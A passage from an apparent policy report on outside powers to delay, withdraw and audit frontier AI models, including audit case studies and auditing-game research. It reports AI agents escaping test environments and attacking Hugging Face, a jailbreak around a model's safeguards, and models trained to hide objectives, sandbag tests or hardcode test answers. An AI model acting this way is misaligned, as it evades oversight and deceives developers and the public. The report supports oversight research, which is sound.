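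PC Gamer described the pause as a core commitment that Anthropic had dropped. Critics can reply to Anthropic's first argument that the old promise was valuable because it could apply even when pausing would hurt the company. A promise to stop only while comfortably ahead applies when stopping would hurt the company least. The incentive problem is harder to dismiss, but letting an outsider decide whether a model had reached the threshold would be one remedy.

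The old promise also had an exception. A footnote in version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Under the new policy, Anthropic has a duty to delay only if it has a significant lead or its competitors are all careful. Anthropic's board approved the new policy without needing any outsider's agreement.

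Anthropic has since softened the change a little. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, it writes that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" in other circumstances too. An outsider would struggle to check whether Anthropic had considered a pause strongly enough. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also had to approve the choice of outside reviewers for risk reports.

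The trust also has something close to a veto when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger competitors already create. In that case, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. But the trust is part of Anthropic's own governance, so this is an internal check.

### Thresholds that keep a duty from applying

The commitment to delay applies only to models that meet Anthropic's definition of "highly capable." In February, a model qualified if Anthropic determined that it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. In July, Anthropic clarified that it would not consider the threshold crossed if overall progress stayed constant or slowed, even if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would have been without them.

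Suppose research used to advance by 100 units a year. The easy discoveries run out, and without AI tools the pace would fall to 50. The tools double that, keeping it at 100. AI now accounts for half of the progress, but Anthropic would not count the model as highly capable, so the duty to delay would not apply.

Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly speed up the development of their successors, and a steady overall pace is some evidence that this has not begun. Anthropic admits that the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize". However, the company's commitment to delay depends on this threshold, which was designed for runaway progress and is a poor test of whether a model could sabotage research or help someone build a weapon.

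OpenAI has two sets of rules. According to Not For Private Gain, its Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to stop further development once it assesses that a model has reached "critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI research. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking this second framework, but the stopping rule is still in the first framework and was left out of the second.

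### Europe's power to withdraw a model

The European Commission has a much stronger power on paper. According to its *Article 93* page, it "may request" that a provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can also request measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only if its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on withdrawal does not mention an evaluation, though any measure must be "necessary and appropriate".

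The AI Act allows the European Commission to fine a provider that does not comply with its requests, so they are more than recommendations. The Commission can also require answers, because requests for information under Article 91 of the Act come with a deadline.

The Commission's AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the company before requesting a measure. If the company then offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. A case that might have ended in a recall can therefore end with measures the company proposed. This could still be a good result, because the Commission can enforce the commitment, whereas Anthropic could remove its pause clause without asking anyone. How good it is depends on whether the Commission knows enough about the model to reject a weak offer.

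Article 93 may also be less useful against models that companies have not released. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model, which the Commission could not have removed from sale. The Commission might have been able to require better safeguards, but only after learning about the model and evaluating it. There is no public sign yet that the Commission has used Article 93.

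### OpenAI's committee and the attorneys general

In October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose OpenAI's plan to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. OpenAI's nonprofit would keep control of the company and appoint its directors. The Safety and Security Committee would remain a committee of the nonprofit's board.

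This committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release, "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains almost the same words. OpenAI therefore cannot escape the committee's authority by setting a high threshold. The memorandum also calls for a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. OpenAI must send that contract to the attorney general but has not told the public which actions it covers.

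The attorneys general kept much weaker powers for themselves. Under the memorandum, California's attorney general gets advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, and 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to certain major changes, such as a change in who controls the company. He can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review such changes. The company's senior staff must be available to meet with his office every quarter. He can go to court if OpenAI breaks the agreement, but nothing in it lets him delay a model himself, and OpenAI's own directors decide whether to stop a release.

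The independence of those directors therefore matters. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the nonprofit's board, but in September every other nonprofit director also sat on the company's board. The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Two directors who had joined both boards since the restructuring run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. OpenAI had until late October to have at least one more director who served only on the nonprofit's board. When CalMatters asked about safeguards for the nonprofit's independence, the company did not respond (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025).

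Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that its requests for more information had held up other models. He said it had met no pushback. His testimony is some evidence that the nonprofit has imposed its values on the company. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) had earlier quoted a critic, Weissman, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no such evidence.

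That is the best evidence that anyone with a formal duty to the public mission has slowed an OpenAI release. But Kolter described requests that the company agreed to, and the public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. It is also unclear whether OpenAI told the committee about its agents' earlier escapes before they attacked Hugging Face.

### What California wants from a court

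California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, the day the company named its first four outside assessors. He alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance by knowingly developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that it misled the public about safety. His office called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

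California Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) adds that the order would require monitoring systems and secure testing environments, and that the state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. Bonta's office counts at least 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its agents. If a court treated each as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, though a court could count violations very differently. The order would matter far more than the penalties, but press accounts do not mention any request to withdraw a model.

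OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. No court has tested the state's allegations.

The suit also suggests that a right to information is of limited use without a way to compel answers. OpenAI had agreed in 2025 to meet regularly with Bonta's office and give it timely information about the company's operations. In September, Bonta opened an investigation into the attack and served a subpoena. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the complaint describes the company's response as "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI disputes that it was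 uncooperative. But if the complaint is accurate, even a subpoena had not produced a full answer after several weeks.

A judge's order would bind OpenAI, but it would come long after the attack. In 2024, California legislators tried to prepare for a faster response with SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed. Before training one of the largest models, a developer would have had to build in the ability to shut it down completely and describe the conditions under which it would do so. The developer would have controlled the shutdown. The attorney general could have asked a court to order one, but no outsider could have stopped a model immediately.

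### Who stopped what in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work or withheld models several times in 2026. For example, ITPro reported that OpenAI would not release its next Astra model, GPT-6.1, because the agent had gone beyond the scope of its tasks. The table lists five of these cases.

| Case | Trigger | Who decided to stop | What stopped | What continued | Who decides on resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
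| Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Apparently a way around Fable 5's safeguards | The US government, for foreign nationals; Anthropic, for everyone else | Customer access to both models | Access to all other Claude models | The US government, which lifted the controls on 30 June |
| OpenAI's cyber tests, July | Agents crashed an internal server | OpenAI | Cyber evaluations, until 7 July | Not reported | OpenAI |
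| OpenAI's Astra, August | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's possible critical cyber ability | OpenAI | Some training and evaluation | Other training and evaluation | OpenAI, which restarted its largest training run on 28 August |
| Anthropic's outside cyber tests, summer | Unauthorised actions by models during testing | Anthropic | Some external cyber evaluations | Model launches, including Mythos 5.1 on 1 September | Anthropic |
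| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, autumn | The model exceeded the scope of its tasks | OpenAI | The planned public release | Work on GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI |

Companies can stop when they want to, sometimes at considerable cost. Anthropic and OpenAI deserve credit for that, and the August pause shows that a large training run can be interrupted and restarted. But these pauses don't show whether an outsider could have forced them, because each company chose to stop. Finding out would take a case in which an outsider wanted a halt and the company wanted to continue. Public anger after the Hugging Face attack may well have influenced OpenAI, but nobody outside the company could require it to stay paused once it judged its safeguards sufficient.

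An outsider with the power to delay could have required OpenAI to publish its updated Preparedness Framework before it resumed its largest training run in August. OpenAI had planned to update the framework before any model reached a critical level, because the existing version did not specify safeguards for such a model. On 18 August, it promised new safeguards and an updated framework. It resumed the run ten days later, and Not For Private Gain reported in September that OpenAI had classed Astra as critical in cybersecurity without updating the framework. The evaluators who signed agreements with OpenAI in November still do not appear to have the power to delay, and the White House Accord does not provide it.

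### The order that Anthropic had to obey

One outside decision was binding in 2026. On 12 June, Anthropic received a US export-control directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States". According to Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*, this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said the order took effect immediately and it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

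National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the export controls on these models the first known use of American export-control powers against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. The government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June and that Fable 5 began returning to users on 1 July.

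This appears to be the only case in 2026 in which an outsider forced either company to withdraw a released model. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic also cut off American customers because it could not separate them from the rest. No evaluator or auditor made the decision, and no evaluator's finding is known to have legally required a frontier developer to delay or withdraw a model.

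Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It believed the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. According to *US Govt Orders Anthropic To Suspend Foreign Access To Fable 5*, the company had reviewed a demonstration of the jailbreak and found that it exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws. Anthropic also said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. The company had an interest in playing down the problem, but the government never published evidence that would let outsiders judge. Shortly before the order, Anthropic had publicly supported giving governments the power to pause dangerous AI systems.

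### The case against an outside veto

A government agency could decide whether to stop or delay a model, using technical evidence from evaluators working inside the company. Developers argue that outsiders lack the expertise to overrule them. Their staff do know their own models best, and Anthropic notes in its policy that no well-established organisations exist for the kind of outside review it wants. But people who know a model well can still make bad decisions, as OpenAI's responders did in June when they let the cybersecurity test continue. OpenAI has also accepted that a committee of part-time directors may halt a release, so it has little basis for insisting that only full-time experts should have this power.

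A better objection is that requiring an agency to approve every new model could delay useful products for weeks at companies that release one every month or two. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have also argued that wide access improves safety because it lets more people help society prepare for AI's dangers, much as seat belts and better roads made driving safer. Both are arguments against routine approval of public releases, and they have little bearing on an unreleased model that is already escaping its test environment. An agency could stop that model after a specific warning without slowing anything else.

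False alarms are the most serious practical problem, because dangerous models may be rare. Suppose that 2 in every 100 models are too dangerous to release, and that an outside test catches 90% of the dangerous ones but also wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. On average, the test will flag 1.8 dangerous models and 4.9 safe ones. If an agency banned every model the test flagged, only 27% of the banned models would be dangerous.

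Now suppose that the first result triggers only a short delay, during which a different team runs a second, equally accurate test. If the two tests make independent mistakes, 1.6 dangerous models and about 0.25 safe ones will fail both. About 87% of the models that the agency permanently stops will now be dangerous, but it will miss 19% of the dangerous models instead of 10%. These numbers are invented, and real tests often make the same mistakes, but the example shows why evidence too weak to justify a permanent ban can still justify a power to delay.

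An outsider with a veto also needs to answer for its mistakes. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department never explained its controls, which followed a Pentagon decision to flag Anthropic as a supply chain risk. No public evidence shows that the Commerce Department acted for political reasons, but a company in Anthropic's position could not easily rule that out. A private evaluator with a veto would raise a similar worry, especially if it also worked for a competitor. Courts protect companies much better because both sides can present evidence and appeal, but California filed its suit four months after the attack.

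Legislators could combine some of the speed of the Commerce order with some of a court's accountability. For example, a law might let an agency halt a model at once for ten working days, with the halt ending then unless the agency had published its reasons and a judge had agreed to extend it. A mistaken halt would delay the company by two weeks, but a halt in early July could have kept OpenAI's cybersecurity tests switched off while someone read the agents' messages.

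## What happened under audit mandates already in force

The Illinois audits are still more than a year away, so nobody can yet study how frontier AI developers respond to such a duty. Other companies have been subject to outside aud
requirements for years, including New York employers that use hiring software, large online platforms in the European Union, and Facebook under an order from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Their records show several ways a company can satisfy an audit requirement, or appear to, while outsiders learn very little.

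### Why a company might comply only on paper

John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt many formal structures because society expects them, whether or not they help with the work. A safety committee, for example, makes a company look responsible to investors and officials. If the committee's rules get in the way, the company can keep the committee and let staff carry on as before, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. They expected such organisations to avoid close inspection because it would expose the gap between rules and practice. Their theory predicts that companies under an audit mandate will readily produce the visible items, such as a policy and an auditor's report, without changing much else.

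Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to the civil rights laws of the 1960s. Those laws banned discrimination but were vague about what an employer had to do, so companies set up equal opportunity offices and complaint procedures. Judges gradually came to treat these structures as evidence of compliance, even where they did little for workers. Edelman called this compliance symbolic, though she accepted that some offices brought real change. Her theory predicts that companies regulated by a vague audit law will largely decide what it means.

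In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors often cannot observe what the public cares about, such as whether a hospital treats its patients well, so they check whether the hospital has a quality-control system and whether staff filled in the forms. His theory predicts clean reports about procedures, with little information about results.

Another, simpler explanation for poor compliance is that companies weigh the cost of obeying against the likely penalty. If so, when nobody is checking, they will skip even the steps they would take only for show.

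### New York's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must hire an independent auditor every year to test the tool for bias by race and sex. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor's main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's success rate divided by that of the most successful group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance. The women's impact ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, and National Law Review's *The Impact of New York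 Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that under the city's guidance employers do not have to act on the result.

Employers also have a lot of discretion over whether the law covers them. It applies only if a tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, which the city's rules define as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions. If an employer bases 40% of its decision on a software score and 30% each on an interview and a CV, the law applies. Outsiders cannot see these weights, and the law stops applying if the employer cuts the score's weight to 33% and raises the interview's to 34%, even though the software still affects hiring almost as much as before.

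In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how many employers were complying. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, randomly sampled from a list mostly of companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, about as long as a dedicated applicant might. The researchers found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13, with only 11 employers publishing both.

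The study cannot show whether the 95% of employers with no visible audit were breaking the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might use one in a way the law does not cover, or might have posted an audit that the students failed to find. It might also be breaking the law, either because it did not know about it or because it was withholding an unfavourable audit. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the public cannot tell how many employers are breaking the law.

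The compliance rate depends on how many of the 391 employers the law covered, which nobody knows. The 18 published audits would mean 90% compliance if it covered 20 employers, but 9% if it covered 200. The researchers emailed the employers to ask, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them, but nobody could check this. The sample also leaned towards professional jobs. The students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice sent only to applicants.

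A longer search by Gerchick and colleagues also found few audits. By November 2024, they had collected 44 reports covering 116 audits, and had found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report they cite, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Some of that software falls outside the law, so the gap between the two percentages does not show how many companies broke the law either.

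### What the published audits leave out

The audits that employers published look suspiciously good. Of the 386 impact ratios in the Cornell study, only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors told Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) for *Auditing Work* that many, and perhaps most, hiring tools on the market fall below that level. Wright and colleagues report that clients of several audit providers paid for an audit and then declined to post it. They also found an employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although it may have done so because it no longer used the tool.

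Employers have good reason to withhold a bad audit result, because an applicant could use it in a discrimination lawsuit. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, and a large lawsuit could cost far more. A lawyer might therefore advise an employer that breaking the audit law is safer than complying.

Even a published audit can mislead. Gerchick and colleagues found that many applicants' race or sex was missing from the data, and that some tools with acceptable ratios could fail the four-fifths rule if the missing information were known. In the earlier example, suppose another 40 women applied without stating their sex and 10 of them advanced. The true success rate for women would be 50 out of 140, or about 36%, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to about 0.71. The researchers also saw employers and auditors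 replace old audits with new ones at the same web address, so only someone who had saved a copy of the old audit could compare the two.

Some of these gaps come from the rules. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) explains that the city largely left auditors to work out how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An employer may exclude particular periods from the data if it discloses this. Most employers also rent their tools, so neither they nor their auditors can usually inspect the vendor's training data or the software's inner workings.

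### Who checked the auditors

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring software to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of those calls never reached the department.

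The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do much more than respond to complaints. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations. (Their firm, DCI, sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.) But the department declined to investigate why it receives so few complaints or to look for violations that nobody had complained about.

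The department's defence is therefore weak, because a low number of complaints is not reassuring if most complaints fail to reach it. Its review also covered only companies that had published an audit, which are probably among the more conscientious ones.

Edelman's theory explains this record best. Employers decide whether a vague law covers them, and Groves and colleagues found that employers, software vendors and auditors had come to define in practice what it required. The department then accepted nearly every audit it reviewed, much as judges had accepted the equal opportunity offices. Meyer and Rowan's theory would predict more audits, since publishing one is an easy way to look responsible. Power's theory does not fit well either, because these audits measure an outcome instead of a procedure, which may be why employers keep them private.

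Enforcement may now improve. *Don't Try This In New York City*, a November 2026 account by the law firm WilmerHale, describes a more aggressive commissioner, plans to add 71 positions to a staff of 450, and a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. Its examples of recent cases include a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash but no penalty under Local Law 144.

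A frontier developer would find it much harder than a New York employer to claim that an audit law did not cover it. Illinois bases coverage on computing power and revenue, which a company cannot change by rewriting its internal policies. Only a handful of companies are likely to qualify, so a missing audit would be obvious. Developers also own the systems that their auditors would inspect. But they write most of their own frameworks, which gives them discretion over what counts as compliance, much as New York employers have discretion over whether the law covers them.

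### Facebook's privacy assessments

A 2012 settlement with the FTC required Facebook to run a privacy programme and have a "qualified, objective, independent" professional assess the programme every two years. Facebook could not decide for itself whether this requirement applied. It hired PricewaterhouseCoopers, which describes these terms in its 2017 assessment, released in 2018.

PwC concluded that Facebook's controls had worked well enough over the two years to February 2017 to give reasonable assurance of privacy. According to Wccftech's *FTC and PwC’s 2017 Privacy Audit of Facebook*, Facebook already knew by then that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had misused the data of millions of users. The public did not learn the full story until 2018.

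PwC did test Facebook's privacy controls. In its 2015 assessment, the section on those controls and PwC's tests of them runs to about 36 pages, and management's assertion to about two. Critics could fairly point out that PwC's opinion was still "based upon the Facebook Privacy Program set forth in Management's Assertion", but the more serious problem was that Facebook had largely defined what there was to test. Its programme consisted of nine assertions supported by 61 controls, according to letters about PwC's assessment that the FTC released in 2018. If none of those controls required staff to find out what an outside app had done with users' data, PwC could find that all 61 worked and still miss Cambridge Analytica.

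The letters also show how a company's structure can limit what an assessment covers. The order confined the assessment to the practices of Facebook, Inc., and Facebook brought companies it had acquired into its formal controls "where appropriate".

This is close to what Power described. PwC gave an opinion on a system of controls, while the public wanted to know whether its data was safe. A later PwC report fits the theory less well. The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy* describes PwC's finding that Facebook had not appropriately designed its procedure for privacy incidents, including misuse of data by outsiders. So the same firm, still working for Facebook, could produce a damaging report, though by then Cambridge Analytica was a worldwide scandal and PwC knew which problems to look for.

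In July 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept new restrictions to settle charges that it had violated the 2012 order (FTC, 2019). The FTC also changed the rules for assessors, who must now base their conclusions on their own fact-gathering, sampling and testing, and may not rely primarily on what Facebook's management asserts. The FTC can approve or remove the assessor.

Facebook's early assessments resemble the Illinois audits more closely than New York's bias audits do. Under both the Facebook and Illinois arrangements, a large technology company hires an auditor to check its compliance with a programme it mostly wrote itself. The FTC forbade assessors from relying heavily on management only after seven years and a scandal. Illinois gives auditors broad access to documents from the start, but no state official can reject or remove an auditor.

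### Europe's audits and the case against X

The European Union's Digital Services Act is designed to avoid several of these weaknesses. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the European Commission designates each one, so it is clear which companies must comply.

Article 37 requires those companies to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Auditors check compliance with the Act, including the duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks" such as harm to elections or to children. The company must give them access to all relevant data and premises and answer their questions. An audit firm may not, in the previous year, have sold the company other services related to the matters audited, and it may not audit the company for more than ten years in a row. If the auditor's opinion is less than fully positive, the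 company has a month to adopt the recommendations or explain why it has not and what it will do instead.

The company still chooses its auditor and writes the risk assessment that the auditor reviews, so Power's concern applies here too. Under Article 40, researchers approved by a national regulator can also request internal data to study systemic risks. If a platform objects that a request would endanger its security or trade secrets, it must propose another way to provide the data, and the regulator decides. If OpenAI refuses a request from Apollo on similar grounds, Apollo cannot appeal to a regulator.

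Article 40 also gives eligible researchers a right to data that is already public on a platform, and this is the part the Commission has enforced against X, formerly Twitter. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million, the first time it had found a company in breach of the Act, according to Pingen's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (2026). The fine also covered X's paid "blue checkmark" and its poor archive of advertisements, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025).

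X's terms barred researchers from collecting public data independently. X had an official procedure for requesting data, but the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* describes it as fraught with obstacles. The Commission gave X 90 working days to fix the problem.

This fits Meyer and Rowan's account of a formal procedure with little connection to what the organisation does. But X could not hide the gap, because researchers who applied for data knew whether they had received it. In this respect, access rights are easier to police than audits, whose readers may never learn what the auditor did not see. The case does not show whether Article 37 audits work, because the Commission's findings concerned other duties.

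Enforcement was also slow and fairly cheap for X. The Commission had opened its investigation in December 2023, two years before the decision, and Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) called the fine lower than expected. X could also challenge the decision in the EU's General Court, so the Commission's reading of Article 40 may not stand. A two-year wait is a problem for researchers studying a social network, and it would be worse for those studying an AI model, which the developer might have replaced many times by then.

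### When mandates changed what companies did

Local Law 144 led some employers to avoid automated hiring tools altogether, even though the city was not enforcing it, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. One employer in the Cornell study said it still used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. It is unclear whether this made hiring fairer, because human recruiters can be biased too and no law requires employers to publish audits of them.

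In December 2025, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that expressly lets people bring discrimination claims based on a practice's effects, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. An employer that learns its software has a low impact ratio now has more reason to fix it, but also more reason to keep the audit private.

The best evidence that audits can improve practice comes from outside the AI industry. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers and the state regulator assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other teams repeat some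 of the measurements. The auditors in this group were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met the standard, and the plants cut their emissions.

Both groups of plants were already under an audit mandate, so the experiment measured the effect of improving a mandate rather than introducing one. Its results still weigh against laws that let a company choose and pay its auditor, as Illinois's does. Copying the Gujarat system for frontier AI would be difficult because no instrument measures a model's safety the way a probe measures smoke from a chimney. But some promises in a developer's framework are easy to check twice. If a company says its staff reviewed 97% of alarms within an hour, a state agency could send a second team to check that figure.

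## Tests of whether narrower access still finds the problem

In Gujarat, researchers could catch a lenient auditor by sending a second team to measure the same chimney. There is no comparable measurement for a model's hidden behaviours, so researchers sometimes run an auditing game, in which they plant a fault in a model and ask auditors who don't know what it is to investigate. Because the researchers know what the fault is, they can vary the auditors' access and check whether those with less access miss it.

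### Games with a known answer

In 2025, Anthropic taught a model 52 false beliefs about reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One was that reward models favour recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. The model learned to do what it believed reward models favoured and to hide that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model and three worked out its hidden objective.

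Four attempts are too few to estimate a success rate, since the result is compatible with anything from about 19% to 99%. The same people can't play the game again because they now know the answer, so Anthropic had AI agents play it. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and study its internals won 13% of the time. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The training-data search and the tools for studying internals were key to winning, which is evidence against limiting auditors to chatting with a finished model. However, Anthropic had developed the agents on the same game, so they might do worse on a new one.

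In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3, whose weights anyone can download. They tried two black-box methods that had revealed something about the hidden objective in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from Anthropic's model. Both almost never worked on the rebuilt model. Inside it, the researchers found a pattern of activations that appeared where the model acted on one of its false beliefs. But the pattern also appears with chemistry terms, and they did not test whether an auditor who didn't know the answer would have understood it.

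Grey-box access did better on the rebuilt model. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares a model's output probabilities before and after fine-tuning. It found words, including "chocolate", connected with at least a third of the 52 beliefs. An auditor would need an earlier version of the model for this comparison, which is another reason to provide checkpoints. The researchers also matched the words against the full list of beliefs, which a real auditor would not have.

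The UK's AISI ran a harder game, in which only some of the models sandbagged, meaning they did worse than they could on certain tests (Taylor, Black and colleagues, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). One team prepared five models and trained two of them to sandbag. The other three did not sandbag, but the team was allowed to give any of the five models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives.

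A second team of three or four people spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and running probes, which are simple detectors that work on a model's activations. The team classified one model correctly. It was over 90% confident that each of the three honest models was sandbagging, and it described one of the real sandbaggers as "the only model that should be deployed", according to the researchers' own summary, *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*.

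The investigators then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct example of the task restored a sandbagging model's full performance. But honest models sometimes improved too, so the investigators still classified only two of the five models correctly, one fewer than if they had called every model honest. Training access was still valuable, because evaluators can measure a model's restored ability to learn how dangerous it could be, without determining whether it was sandbagging.

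### What deeper access adds

In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Charnock and colleagues, including Casper, build on that argument in a paper on access levels. More recent results are mixed.

AuditBench is a set of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues varied how they planted each behaviour and how they trained the model not to confess to it. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

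With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best black-box tool raised this to 58%. It dropped the chat format so that the model continued a piece of text, and it used another AI model to write many different openings. No white-box tool did as well. On the models that were easiest to audit, white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but on those with the more effective training against confessing, they lowered it slightly. On the hardest group, no tool of either kind raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

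A developer could not fairly cite this result to justify giving evaluators an ordinary chat window. The three most successful tools let the agent drop the chat format, write the start of the model's answer, or have the model write the user's next message. An evaluator would need the developer's permission to do any of these.

The agent also made poor use of what the white-box tools showed it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A tool picked up internal activity related to competitive programming, which was a good clue, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a stronger agent or an experienced person might have done better. Even so, an access agreement that gives evaluators a model's activations for three days may not leave them enough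 time to learn what the activations mean.

Some newer white-box tools look more powerful, but researchers have tested them under easier conditions. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), one method ranked the planted objective, such as promoting a fictional brand of mousse, first in all six runs. But the method compared ordinary conversations with ones in which the model was already promoting the mousse, and an auditor who had those conversations could have found the objective by reading them. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) studied a tool that describes activations in plain English. Training the tool for longer improved every measure at first, then made some of its auditing results worse. Its descriptions also include false claims about what a model is representing, although the researchers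 reduced the number of these claims.

The evidence for access to checkpoints is stronger. Apollo Research tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late checkpoint sided with the grader against the developer's wishes 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier one, according to MINT Research. An evaluator with only the later checkpoint could have seen the high rate but not that it had more than doubled.

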